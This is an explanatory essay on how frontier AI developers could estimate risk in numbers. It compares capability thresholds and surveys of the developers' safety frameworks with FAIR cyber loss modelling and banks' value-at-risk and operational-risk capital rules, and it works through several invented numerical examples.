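# Quantitative risk estimation for frontier AI developers

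## What a quantitative risk estimate is, and the case for using one on frontier AI

A quantitative risk estimate states how probable a defined harm is within a defined period, how large that harm may be, and how uncertain both figures are. Insurers use such estimates to set premiums, banks to decide how much capital to hold against losses, and nuclear engineers to judge whether a reactor is safe enough to run. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, mostly rely on capability tests instead. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and others name abilities that would make a model dangerous, test for them, and promise safeguards if the tests find them.

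Company policies of this kind date from September 2023. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one, and four more joined later. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reported in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that twelve companies had published a policy by December 2025. These companies are most concerned about AI helping people build biological weapons, automated cyber attacks, and AI research speeding up to a dangerous pace. There is much less agreement on whether developers can, and should, say how likely those harms are.

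### Risk as three questions

Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick proposed in 1981 that an account of risk should answer three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and how bad would it be? *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) applies the same questions to AI. In finance, "risk" often means uncertainty about returns, good or bad, whereas in safety engineering it covers only harm.

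The answer to "what can happen" is a scenario, a chain of events that leads from a source of danger to a harm. Touzet and colleagues sketch one that begins when a company releases, without sufficient safeguards, a model that can produce highly convincing phishing schemes. Criminals then adapt the model for attacks, existing defences miss the new method, and an attack reaches critical infrastructure. An analyst gives each step a probability. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 50% chance that criminals adapt the model within a year, a 20% chance that defences then miss the method, and a 1% chance that an undetected campaign brings down part of a power grid. The chance of the whole chain is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.01, or one in a thousand per year.

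This multiplication is valid only if each figure is estimated on the assumption that the earlier steps have occurred. Touzet and colleagues warn against treating attack attempts as independent, because attackers learn from failed attempts. An analyst who ignores this will underestimate the chance that an attacker eventually succeeds.

Likelihood can be expressed as a frequency, which is the number of events per period, or as a probability between zero and one. If an event happens ten times a year on average, its frequency is ten per year, and the probability that it happens at least once in a year is almost one. For very rare events, the two numbers are nearly equal. When there are no past events to count, analysts treat probability as a degree of belief and revise it as evidence arrives.

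The severity of the harm is usually the hardest part to reduce to one figure. For example, a company might face an average of ten small frauds a year, each costing $1 million, and a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of a large outage costing $10 billion. The expected loss, the average of all possible losses weighted by their probabilities, is $10 million a year for both risks. But their loss distributions, meaning the range of possible losses in a year and the probability of each, are very different. The table gives the exceedance probability, the chance that the year's losses are greater than a stated amount, assuming the frauds occur independently of one another.

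| Loss in the year greater than | Small frauds | Large outage |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | over 99.9% | 0.1% |
| $10 million | 42% | 0.1% |
| $20 million | 0.16% | 0.1% |
| $50 million | practically zero | 0.1% |
| $5 billion | practically zero | 0.1% |

A company with $50 million in reserve can absorb the losses from the frauds indefinitely. The outage would bankrupt it, and the company's past record would give little warning, since the chance of twenty years without an outage is 98%. Risk analysts use the term "tail risk" for the part of total risk that comes from rare, very large losses. The worst harms that developers worry about are much more like the outage than the frauds, so an expected loss alone would describe them poorly.

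The one-in-a-thousand figure is uncertain. If the analysts would accept any probability from one in ten thousand to one in a hundred, the expected loss from the outage is between $1 million and $100 million a year, and they should report that range to be honest about the uncertainty.

### What a capability threshold measures

A capability threshold is a level of model ability that triggers safeguards. To set one, a developer works out how a model might contribute to a severe harm and identifies the abilities it would need. The developer then tests its models for signs of those abilities. If a model reaches the threshold, the policy calls for stronger protection against theft of the model, for limits on what users can get from it, or both. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve policies.

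OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, has two capability levels. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability could open unprecedented ones. In biology and chemistry, according to the text METR reproduces, a model counts as High if it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. "Counterfactual" means relative to what the same people could do with the tools of 2021. OpenAI does not deploy a High model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the associated risk. For a Critical model, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release.

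Developers act on these thresholds. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, one of its upcoming models. Such a finding is useful to security teams, but it includes no estimate of how many attacks to expect or how much damage they would do.

To get from ability to harm an analyst needs several other quantities, and a simple formula makes them visible:

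extra harm per year = A × (1 − s) × (p₁ − p₀) × H

Here A is the number of attempts each year by people who would turn to the model for help, and s is the share of those people whom the safeguards stop from getting help. An attempt succeeds with probability p₀ without the model and p₁ with it, and H is the average harm of a success. The baseline risk, which would exist without the model, is A × p₀ × H. Uplift is how much access to the model raises the risk, or one of its factors, above the baseline. This simplified formula leaves out people who would never have tried without the model.

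Suppose a model raises the chance that an attempt to cause harm succeeds from 1% to 3%, and each success costs $500 million. With 20 attempts a year and safeguards that stop 90% of them, the expected extra harm is 20 × 0.1 × 0.02 × $500 million, or $20 million a year. With 200 attempts and safeguards that stop half, it is $1 billion a year. The expected extra harm is fifty times higher in the second case, even though the model is the same and would get the same result on any capability test.

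A capability test bears mainly on p₁, and only indirectly, since test performance may be a poor guide to success in the world. Estimates of how many people would misuse the model, how often they would succeed in practice, and how much harm the safeguards prevent have to come from other sources. Touzet and colleagues therefore call capability scores "input parameters to a risk model, not the output". Google DeepMind comes closer than most developers to describing its thresholds in terms of risk. In the version that METR compared, one of its thresholds for weapons of mass destruction refers to additional "expected harm at severe scale", without specifying an amount.

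There are still decent reasons to use thresholds. A developer can test its own model before release, but it cannot easily estimate how many people would attempt bioterrorism. Microsoft defends qualitative thresholds in its policy because they offer flexibility while understanding of the risks is at an early stage. Regulators have so far accepted the approach. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for measurable risk tiers defined in terms of model capabilities, and lets companies decide whether to add risk estimates.

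OpenAI's own plans are similar. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising its framework. By the start of December its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, had proposed industry-wide limits, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time their models were about to pass a set level of capability. OpenAI favours basing these levels on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the continuation of a text, combined with other evaluations. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories. Even perfectly comparable values would not measure the damage that people might do with a model.

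### What surveys of the developers' policies found

The most detailed survey comes from SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored all twelve published policies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it assigns responsibility for them. A policy scores 0% on a criterion it never mentions and 100% on one it covers in an exemplary way. Total scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54% overall, but only 39% in risk analysis, the lowest of the four areas.

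No company stated the risk it would accept as a combination of probability and severity, and none scored above 10% on the criterion for numerical risk tolerance. Some companies defined a level of severity but not the probability they would tolerate. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. xAI's threshold for misuse is more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. NVIDIA's scoring scheme multiplies likelihood, severity and observability, but Stelling and colleagues saw no sign that it connects to particular scenarios.

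Most of the other factors in the formula were missing too. Ten of the twelve policies had little or nothing on changes outside the model, such as attackers growing more skilled. No company set a measurable target for its safeguards against misuse, such as letting fewer than 1% of jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model past them) succeed.

The percentages deserve some caution. SaferAI based the standard on its own earlier proposal and calls it aspirational. It also contributed to the policy of G42, which came third. Its researchers read only published policies, so a company that makes careful estimates in private would get no credit for them, and they assessed a version of Anthropic's policy that the company replaced in February 2026. The criterion is also open to question, because under a limit on the product of probability and severity, the frauds and the outage in the table above would be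 equally acceptable. The central finding is more reliable than the scores, because anyone can check whether a policy names an acceptable probability of harm, while rating a policy 18% or 25% adequate takes judgement.

A newer survey, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), covers evidence up to 3 June 2026. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Seven outside experts graded nine companies for the index. For their safety frameworks, Anthropic received a B−, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C−, while DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The institute concluded that the leading companies' frameworks "sometimes lack quantitative thresholds".

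"Sometimes" is milder than SaferAI's verdict, but both can be true, because a threshold can be numerical without being a threshold of risk. For example, OpenAI's policy has a threshold for AI self-improvement that is met if a jump between model generations takes one fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and this pace is sustained for several months. This is a measurable test of performance, but it doesn't give a probability of harm. The Future of Life Institute seems to have had this difference in mind when it advised Anthropic to adopt thresholds that are both quantitative and tied to risk. Anthropic now publishes periodic assessments of catastrophic risk, but the main claims in its August *Risk Report* (2026) use verbal ratings such as "low" and "very unlikely".

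### The case for numbers

SaferAI has argued for quantitative estimates longer than it has published surveys of this size. Some of the bluntest arguments come from a series of essays by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation concerned with the dangers of AI more capable than people. In April 2025 Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, writing for themselves and not for MIRI as a whole, listed what they wanted developers to disclose:

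- the total risk that the developer expects to be causing;
- the reliability of its mitigations;
- how often its tests raise false alarms and how often they miss a real danger;
- the residual risk it will accept;
- how it arrived at each of these figures.

The three authors expect honest figures to be alarming, and they think disaster is the most likely result if anyone builds superintelligence with the field's current understanding. Their case for disclosure does not depend on that forecast, because a developer that considers its risks negligible would have the same reason to show how it reached its estimate.

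They and SaferAI chiefly hope that numbers would open a developer's assumptions to audit. *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, an essay from SaferAI, describes a conversation its authors say they have had many times. Someone objects that a set of safeguards is too weak because one scenario is quite likely and could kill more than a million people. A colleague disagrees and puts the chance at about 5%. They then argue about whether 5% is acceptable, which no test of the model can settle. SaferAI concludes that every capability threshold contains a hidden choice of acceptable risk, which outsiders cannot challenge unless the developer states a figure.

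Collman and colleagues also want developers to estimate the risk from dangers that nobody has foreseen. A developer could write that it sees a 5% chance of catastrophe through routes it has not anticipated. They would count even that guess as progress, since a 20% chance and a 0.2% chance call for very different decisions. They also say a developer should estimate the probability that its tests have missed a dangerous ability, because an evaluation gives only a lower bound on what a model can do.

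SaferAI cites nuclear power as evidence that publishing such guesses could improve them. On its account, the early estimates were poor, but the duty to produce them forced experts to publish their methods and accept outside criticism, and both the estimates and the reactors improved. The same may not happen with AI. Touzet and colleagues favour quantification but caution that people give too much weight to figures that look precise, a problem critics call false precision. The audit argument succeeds if reviewers who receive numbers and workings find errors they would have missed in a verbal assessment, but fails if the figures mainly make them more trusting.

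Numbers should also let a developer compare safeguards by how much risk they remove. Touzet and colleagues argue that a quantified scenario shows which steps AI makes most dangerous, and so where protection is most valuable. In the formula above, raising the share of users whom the safeguards stop from 90% to 95% halves the extra harm, while making each successful attack 20% less damaging cuts it by a fifth. This ranking holds whatever the number of attackers, because that number multiplies both results. Comparisons within one scenario may therefore be reliable long before the estimate of total risk is. Choosing between spending on biological risk and on cyber risk is harder, because the number of attackers and the harm per attack differ between the two and no longer cancel out.

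SaferAI also argues that if AI risk were expressed in the same units as the risks of other industries, society could weigh it against those risks and against the technology's benefits. Regulators in several fields already use numerical limits, and Collman and colleagues note that NASA frequently publishes both its estimates of catastrophic failure and the levels at which it would halt. According to SaferAI, a regulator can also set a maximum acceptable risk and leave it in place, whereas specific capability thresholds and safeguards need rewriting as models change. These uses all require a reasonably narrow estimate. If a developer can say only that the annual chance of some catastrophe lies between one in a million and one in a hundred, most limits a regulator might choose will fall inside that range, and the regulator won't be able to tell whether the risk exceeds them.

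The remaining claim is that numerical forecasts can be shown wrong. Touzet and colleagues want modellers to check their estimates against incident records, expert forecasts and uplift studies, and to correct their risk models accordingly. Uplift studies compare how well people perform a task with and without an AI model. The overall probability of a catastrophe is harder to check. If the true chance is one in a thousand per year, the probability of twenty years without a catastrophe is 98%. If it is one in a hundred, the probability is still 82%. Twenty years without a catastrophe would therefore provide very little evidence about which figure was right.

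The parts of an estimate are easier to check than the whole. OpenAI's framework requires "robust and effective safeguards" for models with High capability, but a developer whose safeguards let half of all dangerous requests through could still argue about what "robust" means. If the developer had instead claimed that its safeguards stop 90% of such requests, a few weeks of outside testing would show that the figure was wrong and roughly how much too low the resulting risk estimate was.

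## How security teams and banks estimate losses, and why they started

Security teams share some of AI developers' difficulties, since their opponents adapt and victims seldom publish what an attack cost them. Some teams still estimate their likely losses in money. Banks have gone further. Since the 1990s, regulators have let them use their own loss models to calculate part of the capital they must hold. Regulators have since withdrawn some of that permission, for reasons that also affect how far anyone should rely on an AI developer's own figures.

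### The trouble with coloured matrices

Many organisations rate their risks on a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one axis and severity on the other. The cells are coloured, typically from green for minor risks to red for urgent ones. A team can fill in a matrix in one meeting without any loss data. Touzet and colleagues note that the UK's National Risk Register uses one to compare dangers as different as pandemics and cyber attacks, and that the International Civil Aviation Organization recommends one in its safety manual.

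The best-known critique is Cox's mathematical analysis, *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). Suppose a matrix rates annual probabilities between 10% and 50% as medium, and losses between $1 million and $10 million as medium too. An 11% chance of losing $1.1 million and a 49% chance of losing $9.9 million then fall in the same cell and get the same colour. But the expected loss is about $0.12 million for the first and $4.9 million for the second, forty times as much. Cox calls this range compression, and he calculates that a typical matrix may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than one in ten randomly chosen pairs of hazards.

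A matrix can also put risks in the wrong order. On the same grid, a 51% chance of losing $1.1 million is high likelihood and medium severity, which most matrices colour red. A 9% chance of losing $100 million is low likelihood and high severity, which they often colour amber, yet its expected loss is about 16 times as large. Cox found that when the likelier risks tend to be less severe, a matrix can be "worse than useless", because ranking the risks at random would give better results. Eight to Late (2009), a blog that explains his argument, adds that this pattern is quite common because many organisations face both frequent small losses and rare large ones.

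Cox observed that little rigorous research had tested whether risk matrices improve decisions, and he did not measure whether organisations that use them make worse ones. He recommended caution and careful explanation, not abolition. Talbot (2023), replying on behalf of practitioners in *What's wrong with risk matrices?*, argues that many critics blame the tool for people's misuse of it. That defence is fair for a matrix that only displays conclusions reached by other means, but skilled use cannot prevent range compression, which results from sorting continuous quantities into a few categories.

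Advocates of quantification also make the more practical complaint that a manager deciding whether to buy a $250,000 security measure cannot compare its price with an amber risk rating.

### How FAIR builds up a loss estimate

The leading alternative in cyber security is Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR), which Jack Jones, a security executive, devised in the 2000s. The Open Group, a consortium that publishes technology standards, now maintains it. The consortium's *Risk Taxonomy (O-RT)* divides the frequency and magnitude of future losses into factors that an analyst can estimate separately. A companion standard, *Risk Analysis (O-RA)*, explains how to do the calculation.

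An analyst begins with one scenario, specifying who attacks, what they attack and who bears the loss. The next step is to estimate the loss event frequency, the number of times a year that such an attack does harm. A company with good records of similar incidents can take this number directly from them. Otherwise, the analyst derives it:

loss event frequency = threat event frequency × vulnerability

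Threat event frequency is the number of attempts per year, successful or not, and vulnerability is the probability that an attempt succeeds. They correspond to A and p in the earlier formula for AI misuse. If ransomware gangs make four serious attempts a year against a company, and one in twenty succeeds, the loss event frequency is 0.2 per year, or one successful attack every five years on average.

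Analysts can break both factors down further. Threat event frequency depends on how often attackers come across the target and how likely they are to act when they do. That likelihood depends on the gain they expect, the effort required and the danger of getting caught. Vulnerability is the probability that an attacker's capability exceeds the strength of the defences, with both measured as percentiles of the population of attackers. Defences at the 95th percentile stop all but the most capable 5%. If the company's attackers are representative of that population, its vulnerability is 5%. If they all come from the most capable fifth, one in four can get through the same defences, and successful attacks rise from 0.2 to one a year.

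These percentiles are hard to measure. The Open Group compares a security control to a rope, but concedes that security has no scale of force as well defined as the one engineers use for a rope's strength. It therefore advises analysts to estimate factors at the highest level for which they have good data, and to break them down only when that helps with the decision; splitting one guess into six does not by itself make the estimate more reliable.

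The other half of the calculation is loss magnitude, the cost of a successful attack. FAIR separates the primary loss, which follows directly from the attack, from secondary losses, which arise when customers, regulators or others react to it. In a ransomware attack, the primary loss might consist of halted production, investigators' fees and replacement equipment. Secondary losses might include fines, lawsuits and lost customers. Analysts estimate how likely a primary loss is to lead to secondary losses, and how large those would be. If the primary loss averages $2.6 million, and one successful attack in four leads to secondary losses averaging $4.8 million, the average loss per successful attack is 2.6 + 0.25 × 4.8, or $3.8 million.

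FAIR counts only the losses of the organisation that owns the asset. Harm to its customers counts only if it leads to a fine, a legal claim or lost business for the organisation. This is reasonable for a company deciding how much to spend on backups. A frontier AI developer that used the same accounting for a biological attack would leave out most of the harm, because nearly all the victims would be outsiders and their losses could exceed what the developer could pay.

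Analysts enter each factor as a range that they should be 90% confident contains the true value. To test that confidence, The Open Group recommends an imaginary bet devised by the measurement specialist Douglas Hubbard. The analyst chooses between winning $1,000 if the true value is within the range and spinning a wheel that has a 90% chance of paying the same amount. Analysts who prefer the wheel are less than 90% confident and should widen their range.

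### An invented ransomware case

Imagine a manufacturer that expects 0.2 successful ransomware attacks a year. Its analysts put the median loss per attack at $2 million, with a 90% interval from $0.3 million to $13 million. The upper end is much further from the median than the lower end, so they choose a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the loss follows a bell curve. Its spread, σ, follows from the median and the upper limit, because the 95th percentile of a bell curve lies 1.645 standard deviations above the middle:

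σ = ln(13 ÷ 2) ÷ 1.645 ≈ 1.138

average loss per attack = $2m × exp(σ² ÷ 2) ≈ $3.82m

expected annual loss = 0.2 × $3.82m ≈ $0.76m

The average is nearly twice the median because a few very large losses raise it. Under this distribution, 7.9% of attacks cost more than $10 million, so attacks of that size occur about 0.016 times a year (0.2 × 0.079). If attacks arrive independently and at a steady rate, the chance of at least one such attack in a year is 1 − exp(−0.016), or about 1.6%.

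Analysts usually obtain these results by Monte Carlo simulation, drawing many random values for each uncertain factor. For each simulated year, a computer randomly picks how many attacks occur, draws a loss for each one and adds up the losses. In 100,000 simulated years, the manufacturer would have no successful attack in about 82,000. Its total losses would exceed $10 million in about 1,700 of them, slightly more than 1.6%, because two smaller attacks sometimes add up to more than $10 million. This case is so simple that it hardly needs a computer, but simulation becomes more useful when the frequency is uncertain or many scenarios contribute to the total.

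The most likely loss in any given year is therefore zero, the average is $0.76 million, and losses exceed $10 million in roughly one year in sixty. A board that heard only one of these figures could misjudge the risk. The Open Group tells analysts not to report a result more precisely than its least precise input. Since the frequency of 0.2 has only one significant figure, the manufacturer should report the average as about $0.8 million.

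Security teams can use the same model to estimate what a safeguard is worth. For example, stronger login checks might halve the frequency of successful attacks, while well-tested backups might halve the cost of each attack without changing their frequency.

| | Expected annual loss | Yearly chance of an attack costing over $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| No new safeguard | $0.76 million | 1.6% |
| Frequency halved | $0.38 million | 0.8% |
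| Every loss halved | $0.38 million | 0.4% |

The login checks save about $380,000 a year on average, so they are worth buying at $250,000 a year. They break even at about 0.13 attacks a year, or one every seven and a half years. The company doesn't need to know whether the true frequency is 0.2 or 0.3, because it would buy the checks either way. This is what The Open Group means by a "usefully precise" estimate.

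The backups save the same amount on average but do more to prevent a very large loss, because every attack that would have cost between $10 million and $20 million now costs less than $10 million. At equal prices, a company that could not survive a $10 million loss should buy the backups.

These results depend on assumptions that FAIR analysts do not always examine. The standard treats the risk factors as independent. Touzet and colleagues warn that applied versions often also assume bounded or thin-tailed distributions to keep the calculation manageable, which can understate the largest losses. Independence is especially doubtful when several companies use the same software. If ten such manufacturers faced independent attacks, the chance of all ten suffering one in the same year would be less than one in ten million, but a single flaw in software they all use could let attackers hit all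 ten in a week. Analysts use the term "correlated losses" for losses that strike many parties at once because they share a cause. Some researchers propose combining FAIR with Bayesian networks, which represent the dependence between factors explicitly.

### Why companies adopted FAIR, and whether it helps

Demand for FAIR came mainly from people who had to make financial decisions about security. Boards wanted to know whether an expensive safeguard was worth its price, and Touzet and colleagues single out cyber insurers as a strong source of pressure for estimates in money. Bank supervisors made their capital rules a condition of doing business, but no regulator did the same with FAIR. Since 2023, American securities rules have required listed companies to disclose material cyber incidents and describe how they manage the risk, but a company can do both without calculating a probability.

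The FAIR Institute, which promotes the method, explains its appeal to executives in *AI Is Rewriting Cyber Risk* (2026). It argues that executives rarely need to be told a risk exists, but need to know whether it is large enough to justify spending money or restricting a product. The essay also lists European laws under which companies are expected to understand and oversee their use of AI, though this is a much weaker duty than publishing a loss distribution.

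It is hard to say how many companies use FAIR. The Open Group has published the FAIR taxonomy since 2009, and Touzet and colleagues call FAIR a leading method for putting cyber risk in financial terms. They also report that security teams often start with known software flaws and score their severity with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which largely ignores how likely an attack is at a particular company. Surveys by vendors and consultancies suggest that more companies are quantifying risk, but these firms sell the software and advice, and respondents are likely to be people already interested in it. A company may also count as a user whether it ran one FAIR analysis for a single project or uses FAIR to set its whole security budget.

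The evidence that FAIR benefits companies is even weaker, and nobody has shown that those using it lose less money. A convincing study would follow similar companies with and without FAIR and compare their losses and their spending on security. The FAIR Institute's essay makes no such comparison, and Cox's complaint that nobody had properly tested whether matrices improve decisions applies to FAIR too. This is partly because data is lacking. A 2020 systematic review, cited by Touzet and colleagues, found a serious lack of data on cyber losses, especially rare and costly ones. The case for FAIR therefore rests mostly on its logic, since it lets a company compare safeguards and makes its assumptions visible, as the ransomware example illustrates.

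### Value at risk and the test it has to pass

A bank's trading desk has far better data than a security team, because markets record prices every day. In the early 1990s, managers at JPMorgan wanted a single figure each afternoon for how much the bank might lose by the next day. The bank published its method in 1994, and the measure it used, value at risk, spread through the industry. It is the loss that a portfolio should exceed only with a stated probability over a stated period. If a bank's one-day 99% value at risk is $20 million, it should lose more than $20 million on about one trading day in a hundred.

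In one common method, a bank takes the market movements of the last 500 trading days and calculates what each day's movements would do to its current portfolio. It ranks the 500 results and uses about the fifth-worst as its loss estimate.

The bank can then compare its forecasts with what happened, which is called backtesting. There are about 250 trading days in a year, so daily losses should exceed a 99% figure about 2.5 times a year. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision is an international group of central banks and supervisors whose standards countries write into their own law. From 1996, it allowed banks to set capital for trading losses with their own models on condition that they ran this test. If losses exceeded the figure up to four times in a year, the bank faced no penalty. With five to nine times, the bank's supervisor could demand more capital, and with ten or more it presumed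 that the model was faulty.

This test is useful but not very sensitive. An accurate model has about an 11% chance of five or more exceedances in a year. If the true exceedance rate is 2% a day, twice what the bank claims, the model still has a 44% chance of four or fewer. The test detects large errors within a year and moderate ones over several years. It works only because the bank makes 250 checkable forecasts a year.

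During the 2007–2008 financial crisis, several large banks recorded far more exceedances than their models allowed for. The models relied heavily on data from calm years, so they underestimated how far prices could fall and how closely losses would move together. Mortgage defaults in different parts of the United States had looked fairly independent while house prices were rising, but they increased together when prices fell across the country.

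Even an accurate value at risk would have left out part of the danger, because it doesn't measure losses beyond the chosen percentile. Suppose a desk sells protection against a rare default. It collects a small fee on most days, but on any given day it has a 0.5% chance of losing $1 billion. Its 99% value at risk shows no loss, because the chance of that loss is below 1%. A trader whose limit depended only on value at risk could sell more and more of this protection without appearing to add risk.

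The Basel Committee responded in 2009 by making banks also calculate value at risk as if markets were under severe stress. It later replaced value at risk in its capital rules with expected shortfall, the average loss over the worst 2.5% of cases. For the desk in the example, expected shortfall is about $200 million, because the $1 billion loss occurs in a fifth of those cases. This figure does reflect the danger, but its accuracy depends on the 0.5% probability, which a bank that had never seen such a default would have to estimate without data.

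### How banks won and lost the right to model operational losses

Operational risk is the risk of loss from failed processes, people or systems, or from outside events. It includes fraud, computer failures, cyber attacks and legal penalties, so it is much closer to the risks of an AI developer than the risk of trading losses is. Basel II, the committee's second set of capital rules, let banks use their own models to calculate how much capital to hold against operational losses. The legal news service JD Supra dates this option, called the Advanced Measurement Approach, to 2006.

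A bank that used the approach had to hold enough capital to cover its operational losses in all but one year in a thousand (a one-year confidence level of 99.9%). It combined its own loss records with those of other banks, scenarios written by its staff, and an assessment of its controls. Many banks used the same arithmetic as FAIR, with one distribution for the number of losses, another for their size, and a simulation to combine them.

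Banks wanted to model their own losses because the simplest alternative set capital at 15% of average gross income, however well a bank controlled its risks. With a model, a bank could show that it deserved a lower requirement and get some credit for its insurance. Supervisors hoped the prospect of lower capital requirements would encourage better controls and record-keeping. In the United States, regulators required the largest banks to use the modeling approach.

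The ransomware case shows why the results were hard to compare. With the lognormal distribution, the manufacturer's 99.9% annual loss is about $38 million. Another analyst might accept everything up to the 95th percentile, $13 million, but believe that above this level the probability of exceeding a given loss halves each time the loss doubles. The 99.9% annual loss would then be about $130 million. Both analysts agree on the frequency, the median and the whole 90% interval, and a few years of loss records would not show which of them was right. A manufacturer may never need to settle the question, but a bank would need more than three times as much capital under the second estimate as under the first.

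Banks faced many choices of this kind, and every bank had an obvious reason to prefer assumptions that reduced the capital it had to hold. This does not prove that banks manipulated their models, since honest analysts could differ just as widely. Backtesting could not show whether a bank's estimate was too low, because losses would exceed an accurate 99.9% figure only once in a thousand years on average.

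Large legal penalties after the financial crisis showed that a bank's past losses can be a poor guide to its future ones. In 2014, Bank of America agreed to pay $16.65 billion to settle American claims over mortgage securities, many of them issued by Countrywide and Merrill Lynch, two companies it had bought during the crisis. A model based on Bank of America's own earlier losses was unlikely to predict a penalty for other firms' conduct.

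In March 2016, the Basel Committee's *Standardised Measurement Approach for operational risk* proposed removing the models from the capital rules. After reviewing banks' practices, the committee concluded that the complexity of the model-based approach and the wide range of modelling methods had made capital requirements less comparable and eroded confidence in them. It completed the reform in December 2017.

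The replacement starts from the size of a bank's business, as shown in its accounts, and can then adjust the result for the bank's average losses over ten years. The adjustment is deliberately small, so a bank whose losses are twice what the formula treats as normal for its size holds only about 24% more capital. Countries may also ignore past losses. The *Basel III SMA implementation tracker* from ORX, an association through which banks share loss data, lists Australia, the European Union and the United Kingdom among those that do, while Canada, Switzerland and Singapore count them. The UK's new rules take effect in January 2027.

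The British regulator's reasons, as ORX summarises them, go beyond the choice of formula: operational losses have unusually fat tails, and there is little data on them. Very large losses differ so much that one is a poor guide to the next, and old losses become less informative as a bank's business changes. These problems are all at least as serious for frontier AI, where the product can change substantially within months.

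The United States has taken longer. The law firm Orrick (2026) reported that in March the three federal banking agencies proposed to end the approaches based on internal models for banks with at least $700 billion in assets. According to Mondaq's *Basel III Endgame Evolution*, one aim was to avoid the perceived uncertainty and volatility of the existing methods. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* reported that the Federal Reserve was still preparing to finalise the rules on 1 December. *Bulletin 2026-9* (2026) from the OCC, one of the three agencies, describes an operational-risk charge based on the volume of a bank's business. The same package keeps a role for models of trading losses, with a standardised method as a fallback. This difference in treatment fits the fact that a supervisor can check a daily forecast but nobody can check a thousand-year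 one, though regulators did not present it as a rule about which models deserve trust.

Mignola, Ugoccioni and Cope (2016), in *Comments on the BCBS proposal for a New Standardized Approach*, tested the simpler formula on hypothetical and realistic cases and found that it did not respond properly when a bank's risk profile changed. A bank that improves its controls may see little or no reduction in its capital requirement, particularly where the regulator ignores past losses. The reform gave supervisors figures that are comparable across banks but less informative about any one bank.

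Banks kept their models. *Op risk modelling to survive move to SMA* described banks adapting them for Pillar 2, the part of the Basel rules under which supervisors assess each bank individually and can require more capital than the standard minimum. A supervisor can then question a model's assumptions and treat its result as one piece of evidence. An AI developer's estimate could be useful in the same way, even if nobody would permit a release based on it alone.

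### What the capital rules achieved

Modelling became far more common in banks than in security teams because of capital rules. Some banks had begun to calculate value at risk for their own purposes, but regulation made this routine at large trading banks. Regulation also gave operational-risk models a direct effect on how much capital a bank had to hold, and required banks to satisfy supervisors as well as themselves.

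It is harder to establish whether the models made banks safer. Touzet and colleagues state that risk modelling has been shown to reduce risks in finance and insurance, citing works from 2007 and 2010, one of them published before the worst of the crisis. Banks adopted the models alongside new capital requirements, new products and closer supervision, so the models' effect is difficult to isolate. The crisis is strong evidence that widespread modelling did not prevent excessive risk-taking, but we can't tell from it what banks would have done without models.

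The rules had a more tangible effect on record-keeping. To model operational losses, banks had to define them consistently and write them down, and many pooled their records through associations such as ORX. Much of this work has outlasted the models. Canada includes losses above 30,000 Canadian dollars in its capital calculation, Switzerland includes those above 25,000 francs, and Singapore requires all its banks to disclose their loss history, even those allowed to leave it out of the calculation. Security teams have no comparable obligation and still lack good data on their most expensive incidents.

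## Choosing which harm to measure and how much risk to accept

Under the Basel rules, a bank calculates the capital it needs against trading losses by measuring its own losses, in money, over a fixed period. Frontier AI developers have no agreed measure like this. The harms they worry about include deaths, economic damage and people losing control of an AI system. A developer has to decide what to count before it estimates anything, and that decision can determine whether a model looks acceptable.

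### One model, several verdicts

Suppose a regulator allows each developer at most a 1 in 50,000 chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people. A company estimates that its new model has a 1 in 100,000 chance of helping terrorists cause such an event in the first year after release. The chance rises to 1 in 25,000 in the third year because attackers need time to prepare, but in three quarters of those cases they could have used a rival's model instead. The company's internal use of the model adds a 1 in 50,000 chance per year of an equally deadly event. In this invented example, whether the company meets the limit depends on which year is measured, whether attacks that were possible with a rival's model count, and whether internal use counts.

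| What the company counts | Chance per year | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Public use, first year | 1 in 100,000 | Yes |
| Public use, third year | 1 in 25,000 | No |
| Public use, third year, without attacks that rivals' models would have made possible anyway | 1 in 100,000 | Yes |
| Public and internal use, first year | about 1 in 33,000 | No |

If the model also had a 5% chance per year of enabling a cyber attack that caused $20 billion in damage but killed no one, every row would stay the same, because the limit applies only to deaths.

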